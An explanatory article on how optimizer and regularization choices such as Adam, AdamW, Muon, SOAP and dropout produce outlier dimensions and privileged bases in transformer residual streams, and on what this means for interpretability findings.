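# How Optimizer and Regularization Choices Affect What Interpretability Finds

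## Optimizers, regularization and what interpretability measures

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has many billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Interpretability researchers then look for structure in the trained network, such as a direction that represents a concept or a group of weights that performs a recognizable computation.

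The optimizer is the rule that sets the size and direction of each change to the weights. Engineers choose it mostly for speed and stability. But many different settings of the weights can reach about the same loss, and the optimizer, penalties and noise that engineers use in training all affect which one a network ends up with. So some of what researchers find inside networks may come from the training recipe and have little to do with language, images or whatever else the network learned about. This is hard to notice because most of the networks they have studied were trained with similar recipes.

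### One training step

Write θ for the weights and g for the gradient, the list of slopes that give, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Each step computes g on a small random batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest optimizer, then moves every weight against its slope:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Because gradients from small batches are noisy, practitioners usually add momentum, a decaying sum m of past gradients:

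m ← βm + g
θ ← θ − ηm

With β at 0.9, a common choice, a gradient still counts for about a third of its original weight ten steps later.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, this one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

All operations apply to each weight separately. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too close to zero at first, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ before using them. The suggested defaults were 0.001 for η, 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂.

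If one weight has a steady slope of 10 and another has a steady slope of 0.001, SGD moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second. Adam divides each slope by its own typical size, so both weights move by about η. If a slope keeps flipping sign, m averages out toward zero while v does not, so the weight hardly moves. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, its updates also depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written, unlike SGD's.

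Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix S records how strongly the matrix carries each direction in V to its partner in U. Muon takes the momentum-averaged gradient of a weight matrix W, decomposes it this way and throws S away:

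W ← W − ηUVᵀ

A direction that barely registers in the raw gradient now gets the same push as the dominant one.

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so implementations approximate it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes a current version. It first scales the matrix M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then replaces M with aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M ten times. Each round leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. The first eight rounds use coefficients that move the values near 1 quickly. The last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring them very close to 1. For example, a single round turns 0.9 into about 1.002. The method also shrinks the weights slightly at each step and rescales the update so that learning rates tuned for AdamW, a variant of Adam, can be reused.

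*Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) relates these rules by how each measures the size of a change to the network. The step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest depends on that measure. If size means ordinary Euclidean length, the best step is the gradient itself, as in SGD. If size means the largest change to any single weight, the best step keeps only the sign of each slope, which is close to what Adam does when slopes are steady. If size means the largest singular value of the change to a matrix, the best step is Muon's UVᵀ.

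### Weight decay, L2 penalties and dropout

Regularization is anything engineers add to training to keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a constant. This adds λθ to the gradient, which pulls every weight toward zero. Weight decay leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Under plain SGD the two are equivalent, since θ − η(g + λθ) equals (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss without the penalty.

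Under Adam they come apart, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. The penalty's pull enters the gradient, and Adam divides it by √v along with everything else. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical slopes of 1 and the other with typical slopes of 0.01. As long as the penalty is weak, it shrinks the second about a hundred times faster than the first. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the division:

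θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

Both weights now lose the same fraction per step. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient can reproduce this when an optimizer scales the updates to different weights differently. For a simplified optimizer with fixed scaling, they found that decoupled decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty that counts each squared weight in proportion to the size of its gradients. AdamW therefore shrinks weights with large gradients more than Adam with an L2 penalty does. The change reduced test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), momentum alone breaks the equivalence between decoupled decay and an L2 penalty.

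Software libraries long labeled the L2 penalty "weight decay", so two papers that both report Adam with a weight decay of 0.01 may have trained their networks differently. In the usual form of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, so changing only the learning rate also changes the strength of the decay. These details matter most in research on grokking, generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, because weight decay is often the main driver.

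At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction of the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) to zero. This noise discourages the network from relying on any single activation. At test time, dropout leaves all the activations in place.

### What researchers look for inside a network

Most current interpretability research is on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, using hidden units called neurons. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

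A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. The usual working hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so projecting the activation vector onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's core and often implicit assumptions, along with the assumption that any one feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. It also lists a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem, so the term remains somewhat imprecise.

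Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps between these directions cause little interference if few features are active at once. However, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, which makes neurons awkward units to study.

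Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for separating such features. Each is a small extra network that reconstructs an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Its training loss typically combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many directions. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each direction is active and try to name the feature.

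A circuit is a set of weights and activations that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". It needs one attention head that looks at the previous token and another that uses this information to find the earlier occurrence of "Ada".

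### What a training artifact is

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, in which they include the initial weights and the optimizer's settings. An interpretability finding can come from any of these, or from the tool used to obtain it. Four sources are enough for this section.

- **Data and task.** Induction heads are a plausible case, since text is full of repetition and predicting the next token rewards exploiting it.
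- **Architecture.** A network without attention cannot have attention heads, and less obvious constraints come from things like normalization layers.
- **Training settings.** These are the optimizer, learning rate, regularization and so on.
- **The analysis tool.** Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible-looking interpretations of networks that had never been trained, and other work in which autoencoders started from different random values learned different features.

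A training artifact is a finding that disappears or changes when the training settings change while the task, the data and the performance stay comparable. Performance matters here because if a new optimizer removes a circuit and also ruins the model, the experiment has mostly shown that a worse model lacks the circuit. Researchers can often keep performance comparable because, as Simon and colleagues note, many different training algorithms can solve the same task about equally well.

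The word "artifact" can mislead here because a training artifact is really part of the model, whereas an artifact in microscopy is something that the preparation added to the slide and that was never in the living specimen. If a researcher deletes a direction from a model and the model then fails, this is good evidence that the model uses that direction. A second model, trained with another optimizer, might do the same job just as well without a similar direction. The finding about the first model can still be correct, but researchers can't learn how far it generalizes by studying only that model.

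Neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class looked like a promising route to interpretability. Biderman and colleagues recount that one group then found that such neurons damaged performance, and another explained this by showing that they were left over from early training. These neurons were therefore a poor guide to how a good classifier works, even though they were real.

Research on whether interpretability findings generalize has mostly focused on factors other than the optimizer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and dataset. This definition omits the optimizer, though Trott allows that one could add further dimensions. His framework is still useful because it separates several senses in which two models can have "the same" mechanism: the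 parts may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have the same geometry. Changing the optimizer could easily affect some of these similarities and leave others intact.

Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a public suite of language models. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly all the models, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the heads' strength over training. Their position varied much more. These results are solid evidence against dependence on the seed and fairly good evidence against dependence on size within this range. He compared only seeds and sizes, so the results don't show whether the heads depend on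 the optimizer.

### Which optimizers current models use

For about a decade the gap mattered little in practice because nearly everyone who trained large language models used Adam or AdamW, but that has changed. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, August 2026) reports that the strongest language models with a publicly disclosed optimizer all use Muon, one of its variants or AdamW, and that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented. The evidence is a chart of the top 28 models on a commercial intelligence index, updated from the one in *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025). Several developers don't disclose their optimizer, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models overall.

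The shift is easier to see among open models. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) finds that the weight matrices of most leading open mixture-of-experts models are now trained with Muon. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use Muon, while Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses AdamW.

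Much of published interpretability rests on older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, from the years when Adam was the default optimizer. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit analyses examine one model, often at one moment in its training, and that researchers typically do not know whether a circuit found in the smallest GPT-2 also exists in the next size up. A further question is whether the circuit would still appear if the model were trained with a different optimizer. That question is pressing if Muon learns different features from Adam, as *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues.

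A model described as "trained with Muon" may also have weights trained with AdamW. Muon only works on matrices, and the *DeepSeek-V4* recipe keeps AdamW for the normalization weights, some small parameters, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. The first vector written into the residual stream of such a model therefore still comes from weights trained with AdamW. By Hernanz's reading of the technical reports, developers also differ on the router, with DeepSeek-V4 using Muon and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next using AdamW.

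## How Adam singles out individual coordinates

Each token's vector in the residual stream is a list of coordinates, often several thousand long. Nothing in the architecture gives any one coordinate a special role, yet in trained language models a few behave very differently from the rest. Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. These outlier dimensions are a sign of a privileged basis, in which individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause, and their search led them to the optimizer.

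### Why theory predicts no special coordinates

Write x for one token's vector. A layer multiplies x by a matrix W_in, computes something from the result, multiplies that by another matrix W_out and adds the product back to x. Now choose any rotation R, meaning a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity. Change the stream and the matrices together:

x → Rx
W_in → W_in Rᵀ
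W_out → R W_out

The layer now receives W_in RᵀRx, which equals W_in x, so it computes the same thing as before. Its output enters the stream rotated by R, like everything else there. The same method works for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and for the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The model therefore makes the same predictions, even though every number in the stream has changed.

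*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives the exact conditions on R for the full architecture. All layers add to the same stream, so the whole model must use the same R. LayerNorm, a common normalization step, subtracts the average of the coordinates, so R must also leave the vector of all ones unchanged. These conditions remove very little freedom. In the smallest GPT-2, whose stream has 768 coordinates, van Nierop's formula leaves a family of rotations with 293,761 free dimensions. The neurons inside the feed-forward layers don't have this freedom, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would mix them. So the architecture singles out individual neurons but not individual coordinates of the stream.

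If nothing favors particular coordinates, a feature should point in a random direction relative to them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, the feature's component along a typical coordinate would be roughly 1/√1280 of its length, or about 3%. A feature of length 20 would therefore add or subtract about 0.56 at a typical coordinate, and a value of 20 at any single coordinate would be extremely unlikely.

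### Why SGD keeps the symmetry and Adam breaks it

The rotation argument is about the functions a transformer can compute. Training ends at one version of the weights, and it could still favor versions in which certain coordinates stand out.

SGD does not single out individual coordinates. If two copies of a network, one of them rotated as above, are trained on the same data in the same order, their losses are equal, so the gradient of the rotated copy is the rotated gradient of the original. SGD only multiplies the gradient by a number, so its step is rotated too, and the copies still compute the same function after the step. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that two such copies of a transformer give the same outputs at every step of training under SGD, but not under Adam. Adding momentum or weight decay to SGD keeps the copies equivalent, because momentum is a weighted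 sum of past gradients and weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

Training usually starts from independent Gaussian random weights, whose distribution is unchanged by any rotation. SGD is therefore exactly as likely to end at a given network as at any rotated version of it, so large values could line up with a coordinate only by chance.

Adam breaks the argument by dividing each slope by its own typical size. A two-dimensional example is enough to see this. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), and leave out the minus sign that makes the optimizer move downhill. At the first step Adam's corrected averages are just g and g², so each slope is divided by its own absolute value and only its sign survives:

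(3, 1) → (1, 1)

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees. The same gradient reads (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again keeps only the signs, which gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives (1.41, 0):

(3, 1) → rotate → (1.41, 2.83) → Adam → (1, 1) → rotate back → (1.41, 0)

So Adam's step has direction (1, 1) in one coordinate system and (1, 0) in the other, although the loss and the starting point are the same. SGD moves along (3, 1) both times.

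Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to squaring, because squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. The only rotations that make no difference to Adam are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Adaptive step sizes alone don't cause the problem. In what Singh calls scalar-Adam, all coordinates share one average of the squared gradient, so both slopes in the example are divided by √5 and the direction stays (3, 1). Muon's update also rotates with the gradient. Rotating a gradient matrix USVᵀ to RUSVᵀ changes the update from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ.

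Singh checked this in small transformers, using a similar symmetry inside attention heads. A head scores pairs of tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product matters, so rotating both together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started as the same function, but one had its heads rotated. For comparison, other pairs differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷. Under Adam, the rotated pairs separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as the noisy pairs. By the end of training, their query-key products were 56% apart. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, rotated pairs separated no more than noisy ones. Under Muon, rotated pairs drifted apart later in training, but noisy pairs drifted by the same amount, so the likely cause is numerical instability.

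The choice of coordinates can change which function Adam learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained two-layer networks to separate three clusters of points in a plane, a task where the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, it learned a straight boundary that was worse than the straight one plain gradient descent finds. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. The task is artificial, so the size of the effect is little guide to what happens in language models, but the result shows that Adam's dependence on coordinates is not always a harmless matter of labeling.

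### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues needed a way to detect a privileged basis without choosing a threshold for what counts as large. They used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector with coordinates xᵢ and average coordinate x̄:

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]²

The kurtosis was computed over the coordinates of one token's vector and averaged over many tokens. The standard way to choose a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector. So if features point in random directions, each feature contributes roughly Gaussian coordinates. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the whole vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution.

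As an example, take 1,280 coordinates with variance 1 and set one of them to 20. The ordinary coordinates contribute about 3 each to the sum of fourth powers, and the outlier contributes 160,000:

mean fourth power ≈ (1,279 × 3 + 160,000) / 1,280 ≈ 128
mean square ≈ (1,279 + 400) / 1,280 ≈ 1.31
kurtosis ≈ 128 / 1.31² ≈ 74

One outlier among the 1,280 coordinates raises the kurtosis from 3 to 74. A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads the outlier's contribution over all the coordinates, which brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The test therefore detects large values only when they line up with individual coordinates.

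A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that there is none. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis could also give a kurtosis of 3 if the strengths of the features were themselves Gaussian, though they think this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse. A simpler exception is a coordinate that equals 2 on every token, which clearly behaves unlike a random direction but leaves the kurtosis of a 1,280-coordinate vector at about 3.

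Kurtosis values from different papers are not always comparable. Some researchers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) first computes each coordinate's typical size over many tokens and then measures how unequal these sizes are. On this scale, a stream without outliers scores 1, and the maximum is the number of coordinates.

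### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues worked with a 200-million-parameter transformer whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted outliers, meaning values with magnitude above 6, on a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced an outlier at least once, and later layers had more of these coordinates. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, so the heavy tails were specific to the original coordinates.

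LayerNorm's dependence on coordinates can't be the cause of the heavy tails, although it was the most obvious candidate in the architecture. LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies it by one shared number. This version works identically in any rotated coordinate system. The new model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, slightly heavier. Normalization might still contribute in some other way, as He and colleagues argue from models without the usual normalization layers.

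Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add a very large number to a very small one, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating all the matrices of the trained model with the simplified normalization. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose on average by much less than it varies between random seeds, so the trained model works about equally well without its original coordinates.

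That left the possibility that rounding matters during training. To test it, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- **Shared rotation.** The model applies the same rotation whenever a layer reads from the stream and reverses it whenever a layer writes. All layers still compute in one common coordinate system, but the stream between them uses another.
- **Independent rotations.** Every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no two layers have a coordinate system in common.

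Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. With exact arithmetic this would have to happen, because the model would be the original with its stream written in different coordinates. The rotation does change where rounding takes place when layers add their outputs together. If this rounding caused the outliers, they should have lined up with the stream's new coordinates, but they did not.

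The independent rotations are more informative about the cause. With them, the inputs to individual layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one layer alone can produce a small effect, but the large outliers appear only when many layers work in the same coordinates. Because the loss did not get worse, the outliers seem to be a side effect of training that the model does not need.

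Adam probably benefits from treating different kinds of weights differently and gets little or nothing from the alignment of features with coordinates of the residual stream. This would explain why rotation hurt training in two other experiments. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 worse after a random rotation of its weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports significantly worse training for a GPT-2 of about the same size. These rotations mix weights from all over the network, whereas Elhage and colleagues mixed only coordinates of the residual stream. In the first of these papers, rotations within a layer also did less damage than rotations of the whole network.

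After Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization and rounding, Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depends on coordinates. They called their conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination. They had not trained a model without Adam, and they allowed for another, unidentified mechanism.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the missing experiment in 2024, training the same 12-million-parameter transformer first with Adam and then with SGD with momentum. They used TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories simple enough that even very small models trained on it learn to write coherently. With Adam, the model developed clear outlier dimensions, and its excess kurtosis rose throughout training to more than 100. With SGD, its excess kurtosis stayed at about 0 throughout.

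SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, which was practical only because an Adam run took less than 15 minutes on a single modern GPU. The runs had the same architecture, data and performance and differed only in optimizer settings and training length, so at this scale outlier dimensions meet the definition of a training artifact.

The difference in outliers is probably due at least partly to Adam's scaling and not just to the extra steps, since by the symmetry argument SGD has no way to favor a coordinate however long it runs. He and colleagues also compared the two optimizers on a 15-million-parameter network without attention that classifies small images, where both converge at similar speeds. The SGD network again had milder outliers.

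SGD and Adam differ in more than their treatment of coordinates, however. Comparing Adam with scalar-Adam would be cleaner, because scalar-Adam keeps the adaptive step size and drops only the separate scaling. Singh made this comparison on a simpler problem, recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from so few measurements that many matrices fit the data. Adam's solution had a relative error of 0.57 and scalar-Adam's had 0.20. A third version gave each row of weights its own step size, which preserves the rotation symmetry, and its error was 0.46. By this measure, breaking the symmetry accounted for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and unequal step sizes as such accounted for the rest. The split could be very different for outlier dimensions, which are more closely tied to coordinates than recovery error is.

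The finding by Caples and Neuhaus that SGD avoids outlier dimensions should also hold in large models, apart from small effects of normalization and rounding, because the symmetry argument does not depend on model size. That argument doesn't predict how strong Adam's outliers will be, so their strength has to be measured for each kind of model.

*S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks easier to run at low precision, concludes more broadly from this line of work that extreme magnitudes in trained transformers are preventable artifacts of AdamW. Outlier dimensions can fairly be called preventable, given the matched losses, but the method in *S2D* targets the largest singular values of the weight matrices. A rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates but leaves every singular value unchanged, so evidence that outliers disappear under rotation gives only indirect support to a claim about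 singular values.

### Why particular coordinates grow

A broken symmetry allows coordinates to differ, but it doesn't explain why a few become enormous. Adam's individual steps favor changes of equal size instead. For example, suppose the first update to a matrix that writes to the residual stream is computed from a single token. Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the update changes every coordinate of that token's output by the same amount, up or down. An equal mix of +1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, so outliers must build up over many steps.

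Outliers may arise because some coordinates get pushed more consistently than others. Adam moves weights with steady gradients furthest, so a coordinate that starts with a slight bias could keep growing if many layers read it and push it the same way. This would fit the experiment with independent rotations, in which layers shared no coordinates and the outliers nearly vanished. That experiment did not track how individual coordinates grow, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

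He and colleagues raised ε, the constant in Adam's denominator √v + ε, in transformers with 130 million parameters. A larger ε makes step sizes more similar across weights, because it limits the boost that weights with small gradients receive. The kurtosis fell steadily as ε went from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Optimizers such as SOAP, which in effect runs Adam in rotated coordinates, also reduced it. He and colleagues then split the change in kurtosis at each step into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts that depend on higher powers of it. The higher-power parts accounted for most of the growth, so outliers come largely from steps too big for a linear approximation to hold.

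Smaller learning rates gave smaller outliers in the transformers that He and colleagues trained. But when Singh fitted matrices to satellite and aerial images, Adam's solutions stayed far from those of gradient descent even at very small learning rates. Adam may therefore still depend on the coordinate system after the outliers have shrunk.

None of this explains which coordinates will grow, or why a model ends up with a few dozen outlier dimensions rather than two or five hundred. He et al. describe the mechanisms as largely unknown. Caples wrote in a comment that Adam collects statistics for each coordinate and that this "somehow" leads features to align with the coordinates. Caples also guessed that a privileged basis would survive a switch from Adam to SGD halfway through training, since SGD neither favors nor opposes alignment with coordinates. Testing this at the scale of TinyStories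 would take little compute.

### Directions that are special because of their content

Researchers have also begun to call directions in the residual stream "privileged" for reasons unrelated to coordinates. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) uses the predicted token's vector in the unembedding matrix as a reference direction and splits the stream around it in each of 18 models from six families. The predicted token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the final state of the stream.

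The method first removes the part of each vector that lies along the reference direction. It then sorts the remaining directions into three groups: the few along which a set of prompts differ most, the next few, and the thousands left over. In ten instruction-tuned models, the first group had an effective dimension of only about four on simple questions, regardless of the model's width. Guda then scrambled each group at every step while the models continued short prompts. Scrambling the first group changed the first token in 64% of cases. Scrambling the second typically left the text unchanged for several tokens before it diverged.

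These results are weaker evidence for the reference direction than they may seem. Guda finds it striking that this direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically within a degree or so of perpendicular to any given axis, so a nearly right angle is expected by chance. And because the reference direction is one among thousands, removing it may hardly affect which directions vary most. The scrambling results could then mostly show that directions with a lot of variation matter sooner than directions with little. Guda does have some evidence that the reference direction adds something, since on the most varied prompts an ordinary ranking by variance recovered only 46% of one geometric pattern that the method finds. Guda lists the natural control, repeating the analysis with the vectors of other tokens,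 as still to be done.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic define special directions by their effect on what a model might say. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the stream would alter its final state at the same and later tokens, then average the result over a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token, which represents a general readiness to say that token now or later. The researchers found that only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

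Both definitions still apply after a rotation. If one rotates the stream together with all the matrices, the unembedding vectors and the directions that Gurnee and colleagues compute rotate too, and the special directions still correspond to the same tokens. A model trained with SGD could therefore have these directions even though none of its coordinates stands out, so finding them is not evidence of a privileged basis in the sense that Elhage and colleagues meant.

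Such findings could still depend on the optimizer. Neither study compares models trained with different optimizers, and optimizers also affect properties that stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. One such property is a matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses. In Singh's small transformers, the change that training made to each head's query-key product had an average effective rank of 17.1 under Adam and 12.3 under SGD.

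## What else produces outlier dimensions, and what they do

Adam's separate scaling of each weight lets individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out, but the size of these outliers also depends on other training settings and on the architecture. Some models still have very large outliers after training with a rotated version of Adam or with Muon. Researchers disagree about whether outlier dimensions do anything useful.

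Much of the evidence comes from three studies that measure outliers on different scales, so their numbers are comparable only within a study. He and colleagues use their own score, whose lowest value is 1. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, use ordinary kurtosis. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, use excess kurtosis, which is ordinary kurtosis minus 3. Kaul and colleagues also calculate that when one coordinate dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a wider model gets a higher score for the same pattern.

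### Dropout, learning rate and SOAP

He and colleagues trained a series of 125-million-parameter OPT models on books and Wikipedia, changing one setting after another. The table gives the results for the standard Pre-LN architecture, which normalizes the input to every layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the perplexity after quantization, which here means rounding weights and activations to 8-bit integers. Quantization makes models cheaper to run, but outliers interfere with it by stretching the range that the few available integers have to cover.

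| Training settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Also a higher learning rate (0.001 instead of 0.0004) | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Also a larger ε (10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸) | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, with ε back at 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |

The SOAP run went back to the small ε, so the third row is the fair comparison. Kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1, and the model also got better at predicting text.

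SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates. For each weight matrix with gradient G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, whose eigenvectors define the rotation. SOAP rotates the gradient into these coordinates, applies Adam's scaling and rotates the resulting step back. It recomputes the rotation periodically during training. SOAP therefore still uses Adam's scaling, but not in the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. He et al. saw the same reduction when they rotated AdaFactor, another diagonal optimizer. Outside language modeling, Zhang and Zhu (2026) report in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* that image-compression networks also have fewer activation outliers with SOAP than with Adam.

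Removing dropout nearly doubled the kurtosis. It raised kurtosis even more, from 4.5 to 28.8, in a variant with gated attention, where the model can scale down the output of each attention head. He and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a plausible explanation is that dropout penalizes relying on a single large coordinate. Suppose a layer's inputs must sum to 10, and dropout removes each activation with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. The variance of the total is about 11 if one coordinate supplies all 10, but only about 1.1 if ten coordinates supply 1 each.

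The learning rate had a less consistent effect. Raising it increased the kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4 in the Pre-LN model but left it at 28.8 with gated attention. In other models, which had 130 million parameters, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing training.

A larger ε usually reduces outliers too. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but it also slowed convergence considerably. That comparison doesn't hold performance fixed, so it is weaker evidence of a training artifact than the SOAP result.

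SOAP doesn't fully eliminate outlier dimensions. With gated attention, it lowered the kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7, about as much as the larger ε did. The kurtosis figures have no error bars, so small differences between them mean little.

Showing that an optimizer produces easily quantized models doesn't show that it removes outlier dimensions. He and colleagues report a strong correlation between robustness to quantization and the absence of outliers. But within the AdamW rows of the table, the model with the lower kurtosis (43.6) degraded far more when quantized than the one with the higher kurtosis (61.4). In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and Alistarh (2025) found that neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest to the average activation predicts how much quantization degrades models trained with different optimizers.

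### Normalization and activation functions

Every kind of normalization layer that He and colleagues tried with AdamW led to outliers. The simplest kind, which has no trainable parameters, gave the highest kurtosis. Outliers can therefore form under Adam without trainable scales for individual coordinates.

Removing normalization had a much larger effect. Normalization layers keep training stable, so He and colleagues needed another way to do that. Their "Outlier Protected" design multiplies each layer's output by a small constant before adding it to the residual stream, and limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing only the vectors that attention heads compare. At 1.2 billion parameters, this design and the standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, with both models trained using AdamW, they reached about the same loss, but the peak kurtosis was under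 10 with the new design and over 600 with the standard one.

Changing either the optimizer or the architecture can avoid most of the outliers. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between diagonal optimizers and normalization at the input of each layer, and that neither is enough by itself. The evidence for normalization's role is somewhat unclear because their design also included other changes, and one of these, scaling down the layers' outputs, reduced outliers even in a model that kept its normalization.

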